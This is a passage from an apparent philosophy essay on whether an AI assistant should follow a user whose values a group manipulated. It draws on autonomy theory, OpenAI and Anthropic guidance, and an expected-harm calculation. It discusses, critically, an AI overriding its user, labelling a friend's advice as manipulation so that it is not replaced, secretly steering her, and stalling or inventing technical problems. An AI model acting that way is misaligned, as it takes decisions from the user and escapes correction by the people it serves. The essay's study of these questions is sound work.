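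Todd gives the standard objection. Neuroscientists who control a chip in Jones's brain could give him the desire to rob the store and, to meet Frankfurt's condition, the desire to have that desire. Many people would deny that he then acts freely. What the philosopher Michael McKenna calls a soft-line reply is that the manipulated Jones lacks something that free people have. A hard-line reply is that he does act freely and that this isn't absurd. Frankfurt took the hard line, because he thought that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and that even someone whose whole character came from a manipulator could be responsible for what he did with it.

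Alfred Mele, who invented the story of Beth and her dean, used it to argue that history does matter. Beth has a colleague, Ann, who became a driven scholar by her own efforts. The brainwashing gives Beth the same values as Ann, and afterwards both women endorse them equally. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous with respect to these values and Beth is not, so the difference must lie in how they acquired them. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), he argued roughly that a value is not a person's own if it came about by bypassing her capacity to control her mental life, she didn't arrange this herself, and she is practically unable to give the value up. This can explain why most childhood values are unobjectionable. A six-year-old has little of this capacity to bypass, and most adults can give up the values they learned as children. But the account is less helpful with Ana, who did a good deal of thinking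 while the group worked on her.

Todd also asks what difference it makes whether an intentional agent or chance puts the causes of someone's actions in place. If a brain injury had given Beth the same values, they would seem no more her own. This suggests that Beth's lack of control matters more than the dean's involvement.

John Christman considers both how a person came to have a value and whether she endorses it. In 1991 he asked whether she would have resisted the development of a desire if she had been paying attention to that process. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009) he asked instead whether she would feel alienated from a value if she reflected on how she came to have it. Alienation here means wanting to disown the value, which is stronger than disapproving of it. Her reflection counts only if nothing in her circumstances distorts it.

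Christman's test is useful because Ana judges the value, not the AI. The AI can tell her what it has learned about the group and see whether she still regards the value as hers. But the group may have taught her to be grateful for its methods. She might answer that the members cut her off from her old friends because those friends were holding her back. The AI would then have to judge whether her reflection was distorted, which is also a difficulty for the impairment reading of the bypassing account.

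These philosophers were mainly asking when people are free, autonomous or responsible. Even if Frankfurt is right that Ana would be responsible for her gift, an assistant who knew how the group had treated her might still owe her a warning.

### A suspect origin and a refuted value

The epistemologist John Pollock distinguished two ways a belief can lose its support. Someone sees a wall that looks red. If a reliable friend tells her that the wall is white, she has evidence that her belief is false. If she learns only that a red light is shining on the wall, she can no longer rely on how it looks, but the wall may still be red. A finding of manipulation is like learning about the red light. It weakens the support Ana's endorsement gave to her new value, but it doesn't show that the cause matters less than she thinks.

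A finding of manipulation also does not restore Ana's old value. A jury that learns a witness was bribed can fall back on the other evidence. But Ana no longer cares most about anti-poverty work, so an AI that fell back on her earlier priorities would be acting on values she no longer holds, and it would need a separate argument for doing so.

Ana's values help her AI guess what she wants when she has given no instruction, and they shape the instructions she does give. If the AI finds that she was manipulated into those values, it has good reason to be cautious about its guesses. For example, if she has said nothing about next year's budget, it should not assume that she wants all of it to go to the new cause. But when she gives an explicit instruction, part of the AI's reason to follow it is that she is entitled to decide, however she came by her values.

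Contract law makes a similar distinction. In England and the United States, a contract obtained by undue influence is usually voidable, which means that the victim may cancel it or keep it. Courts may disregard her decision to keep it if she was still under the influence when she decided. But a stranger who noticed the influence could not cancel the contract for her.

Sarah Buss goes further and doubts that what makes manipulation wrong has much to do with autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued in 2005 that manipulators usually rely on their targets to make their own choices, so they don't take those choices away. She also denied that an autonomous person would rationally reject all manipulation, because much of it is benign or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which people often cultivate through behaviour that one could fairly call manipulative.

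Her opponents can define autonomy so that false information and pressure reduce it. Someone with false beliefs about how to reach the goals she chose is less able to reach them. This reply works well when a manipulator misleads someone about means, but the group changed Ana's goals, and she may be fully able to pursue the new ones. Her opponents would have to say that the pressure itself or the isolation damaged Ana's autonomy.

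Even if they are right, overriding Ana wouldn't necessarily restore what she lost. Massimo Renzo argues that someone who manipulates you into achieving your own goal still imposes an end on you, because he doesn't leave you free to choose whether and how to pursue it. An AI that secretly steered Ana back to her old programmes would also impose an end on her, and with less excuse, because she no longer has that goal.

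### The AI as judge

Ana's AI is also poorly placed to judge her impartially. It may have caused the change itself, for example by summarising the old programmes' reports in dull tables while passing on the new cause's photographs. It could then have done more than the group to shift her concern, and it would be investigating its own conduct. It may also favour her old values because nearly everything it knows about her dates from when she held them.

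Each finding of manipulation would also give the AI more power over Ana. Suppose her friend persuades her to replace it with a human accountant. If the AI could classify his advice as manipulation and disregard her decision, it could keep its role. It could do this without any desire for power, since developers who trained it to keep its users might accidentally produce the same tendency. One partial safeguard is to ask whether the AI would have found the same evidence suspicious if Ana had changed her mind in the opposite direction. Another is to have somebody else examine the evidence, especially when her decision concerns the AI.

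Nora Ammann gives a more general reason for caution, that blocking legitimate value change is itself a harm. She considers the objection that preventing a legitimate change may not always be wrong, and replies that a society that arbitrarily kept people from pursuits that might change their values would be authoritarian. It would deny them freedom in two senses, by subjecting them to arbitrary power and by preventing them from shaping their own lives. She adds that anyone who wants to keep their own ability to grow should want to protect other people's. She also argues, adapting John Stuart Mill, that people should protect their ability to change their minds because they have often been wrong about what is valuable.

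The point about arbitrary power applies even to an AI that rarely intervenes. If Ana's AI could set aside her instructions whenever it judged her values corrupt, she would depend on its approval even in years when it obeyed her.

An AI that preserves people's ultimate values may still harm them, though someone might object that people don't want those values to change. Ana may always have wanted to go on learning what matters, and few people can say which of their values are ultimate and which are only their current best guess.

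An AI can also block change without overriding anybody. Ammann, drawing on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, describes how an explicit measure of a value narrows people's attention. Students who pursue high grades may stop noticing forms of curiosity and wisdom that grades don't record, and so lose the chance to care about them more. Ana's AI might rate every proposal by how many households it would lift out of poverty and show her only those with the highest ratings. She would then seldom see anything that could change her priorities, even if the AI never refused an instruction.

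### Two kinds of error

How sure the AI should be before it overrides Ana depends on how bad it would be to override a sincere change or to obey a corrupted one.

Suppose for illustration that there is a 30 per cent chance that Ana's new value is illegitimate, since most warnings may be false when manipulation is rare. Suppose also that each error does 100 units of harm if nobody can undo it. The expected harm is then 30 units if the AI obeys and 70 if it overrides her. Now suppose that a month's delay does 5 units of harm and has an even chance of revealing the truth, and that the AI obeys if the truth is still unknown. The expected harm of delaying is 5 plus half of 30, or 20 units, so delay is the best choice. It would still be best as long as the chance of learning the truth was more than one in six.

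The result changes if Ana can recover the money. If reversing a mistaken payment would cost only 10 units, obeying her has an expected cost of 3, which is less than the cost of waiting, so the AI should do as she asks.

The same arithmetic can also favour overriding Ana. If wrongly obeying her and wrongly overriding her were equally bad, the AI would override her once the chance of corruption passed 50 per cent. If wrongly obeying were four times as bad, the threshold would fall to 20 per cent. But how bad each mistake is depends on which values the AI uses to judge it. Closing a shelter in her city may be a disaster by Ana's old values, while leaving the new cause without money may be one by her new values. An AI that calculated the stakes by her old values would find reasons to override her almost whenever her values changed. Reversibility is easier to assess neutrally, because Ana could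 see the point of keeping a choice open both before and after the change. It is not completely neutral, since the new cause may need money urgently and lose more from a delay than the old one does.

The calculation also leaves out what happens when many people use the same AI. A friend who wrongly decides that Ana has been manipulated makes one mistake, but a widely used model with the same bias would repeat it with thousands of people. People who expected the model to resist their new values might also stop telling it about those values.

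### What the developers tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish guidance that bears on Ana's case. In Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Askell and Carlsmith tell Claude never to manipulate or deceive users. They count selective emphasis and misleading implication as deception, even when every statement is true. They also tell Claude to respect users' right to make decisions within their own lives. If Claude disagrees with how a user wants a software bug fixed, it may voice its concerns but should try to fix the bug the user's way. It should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants.

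Other passages would give Claude reason to speak up about the group. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to care about people's long-term flourishing, and they describe flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation as corrosive. They also want it to consider how reversible a harm is and whether it affects third parties, such as the people who rely on Ana's grants. But none of these passages gives a rule for discounting someone's values because of how she acquired them. The principles on honesty and manipulation apply only to Claude's own assertions, so they don't settle how it should treat someone whom others have manipulated.

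OpenAI revised its guidance, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't address. One of the revised document's five main values is human agency, which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI also added guidance on how a model should use past conversations and memories to judge what someone wants.

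*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a model which privately decides what a user "really" wants puts its own judgment in place of hers. The model may point out overlooked consequences and help her reflect, for example before she sends an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide as a decision she has already made. This rule would stop Ana's AI from acting on what it thinks a fully informed Ana would choose, although it could still use that prediction to decide what to tell her.

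The previous edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) prohibits using the company's models to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. Under its rule for conflicting instructions, a later message replaces an earlier one of equal authority. According to Mowshowitz, the new edition keeps the same prohibitions and essentially the same system for ranking instructions. Ana's order to move the fund would therefore replace her standing order to support anti-poverty work, regardless of what had changed her mind. The 2025 edition lets a model set aside an instruction it suspects is mistaken, but to use that exception here, the AI would have to call Ana's new value a mistake.

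OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company doesn't want its models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A company whose models decided which of their users' values were genuine would face much the same objection.

None of this guidance covers when a model should discount a principal's changed values. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, so a model can't learn from them what to do in difficult cases. The angry email is an easy case, because the sender will probably regret it by morning. Ana's gift is harder, because she may never regret it, even if the group manipulated her into it.

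### Ana's instruction

Suppose the fund holds £2 million and pays out £200,000 a year. Ana tells her AI to transfer the whole £2 million to the new cause by Friday. The AI knows that she agreed to this at two in the morning after hours of argument. It has also found that the group's story about her old friends mocking her work was false.

The AI can begin by telling Ana what it noticed, and it should give her the facts without a verdict. She can check a claim like "I found no message in which your friends mocked you." If the AI says "you have been manipulated," she may defend the group or distrust everything its members told her, including what was true. The AI should also admit what it doesn't know, such as what the members said to her in person. Ana may show its message to the group, whose members could use it as proof that outsiders are against her. The AI should therefore word the message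 carefully, but that risk hardly justifies saying nothing about a lie that may have ended several of her friendships.

The AI can also ask her whether the false story affected her decision and whether she would mind if the transfer proved permanent. It need not ask what she meant, because her instruction is clear. It should ask once or twice and then stop. If it raised the subject every morning until she gave in, she would be yielding to pressure again, this time from the AI.

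If Ana has heard only one side, the AI can supply the other. It might prepare a short account of what the old programmes would lose and the best case for the new cause. If it instead answered ten facts on one side with ten on the other, chosen for their effect, that would be deceptive under Askell and Carlsmith's rules, because selective emphasis can create a false impression. The AI should include the old programmes' failures and tell Ana that it chose the material and may be biased towards the causes it has managed for years.

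Delay is useful mainly because the transfer would be hard to reverse. The AI could propose sending the new cause £200,000 now, as this year's grant, and deciding about the remaining £1.8 million in a month. Ana could then see whether her view held after some sleep and a talk with an old friend. She should also decide whether the old programmes receive money in the meantime, because paying them automatically would favour her earlier values. If she agrees to wait, the AI has not overridden her. If it stalls without telling her, or invents a technical problem, it deceives her and takes the decision away from her for as long as the delay lasts.

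Ana might also have named someone in advance whom the AI could consult if it became worried about her. Financial firms do something similar. FINRA, the American brokerage regulator, tells firms to try to get the name of a trusted contact from each individual client, and lets them hold a payment temporarily if they reasonably believe that someone is exploiting an older client. Those rules address exploitation, not sincere changes of priorities. Ana's contact might also be one of the friends she has fallen out with, and might just prefer her old cause. It would therefore be safer to let the contact talk to her and examine the AI's evidence than to give them a veto. The AI should tell Ana that it is contacting them. If she withdrew her permission, the AI would face the usual difficulty of choosing between her earlier and later wishes.

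If Ana considers all this and still wants to move the remaining money a month later, when she is rested, the AI should move it. It may say it still has doubts and suggest yearly payments instead of a single transfer, but the decision is hers. The AI could justify refusing without judging her values if, for example, the governing document restricted the fund's money to anti-poverty work, or the receiving account belonged to a member of the group instead of a charity. If the AI had evidence that the members were threatening Ana or had drugged her, it should seek help from people with the authority to protect her, such as her fellow trustees, a court or the police.
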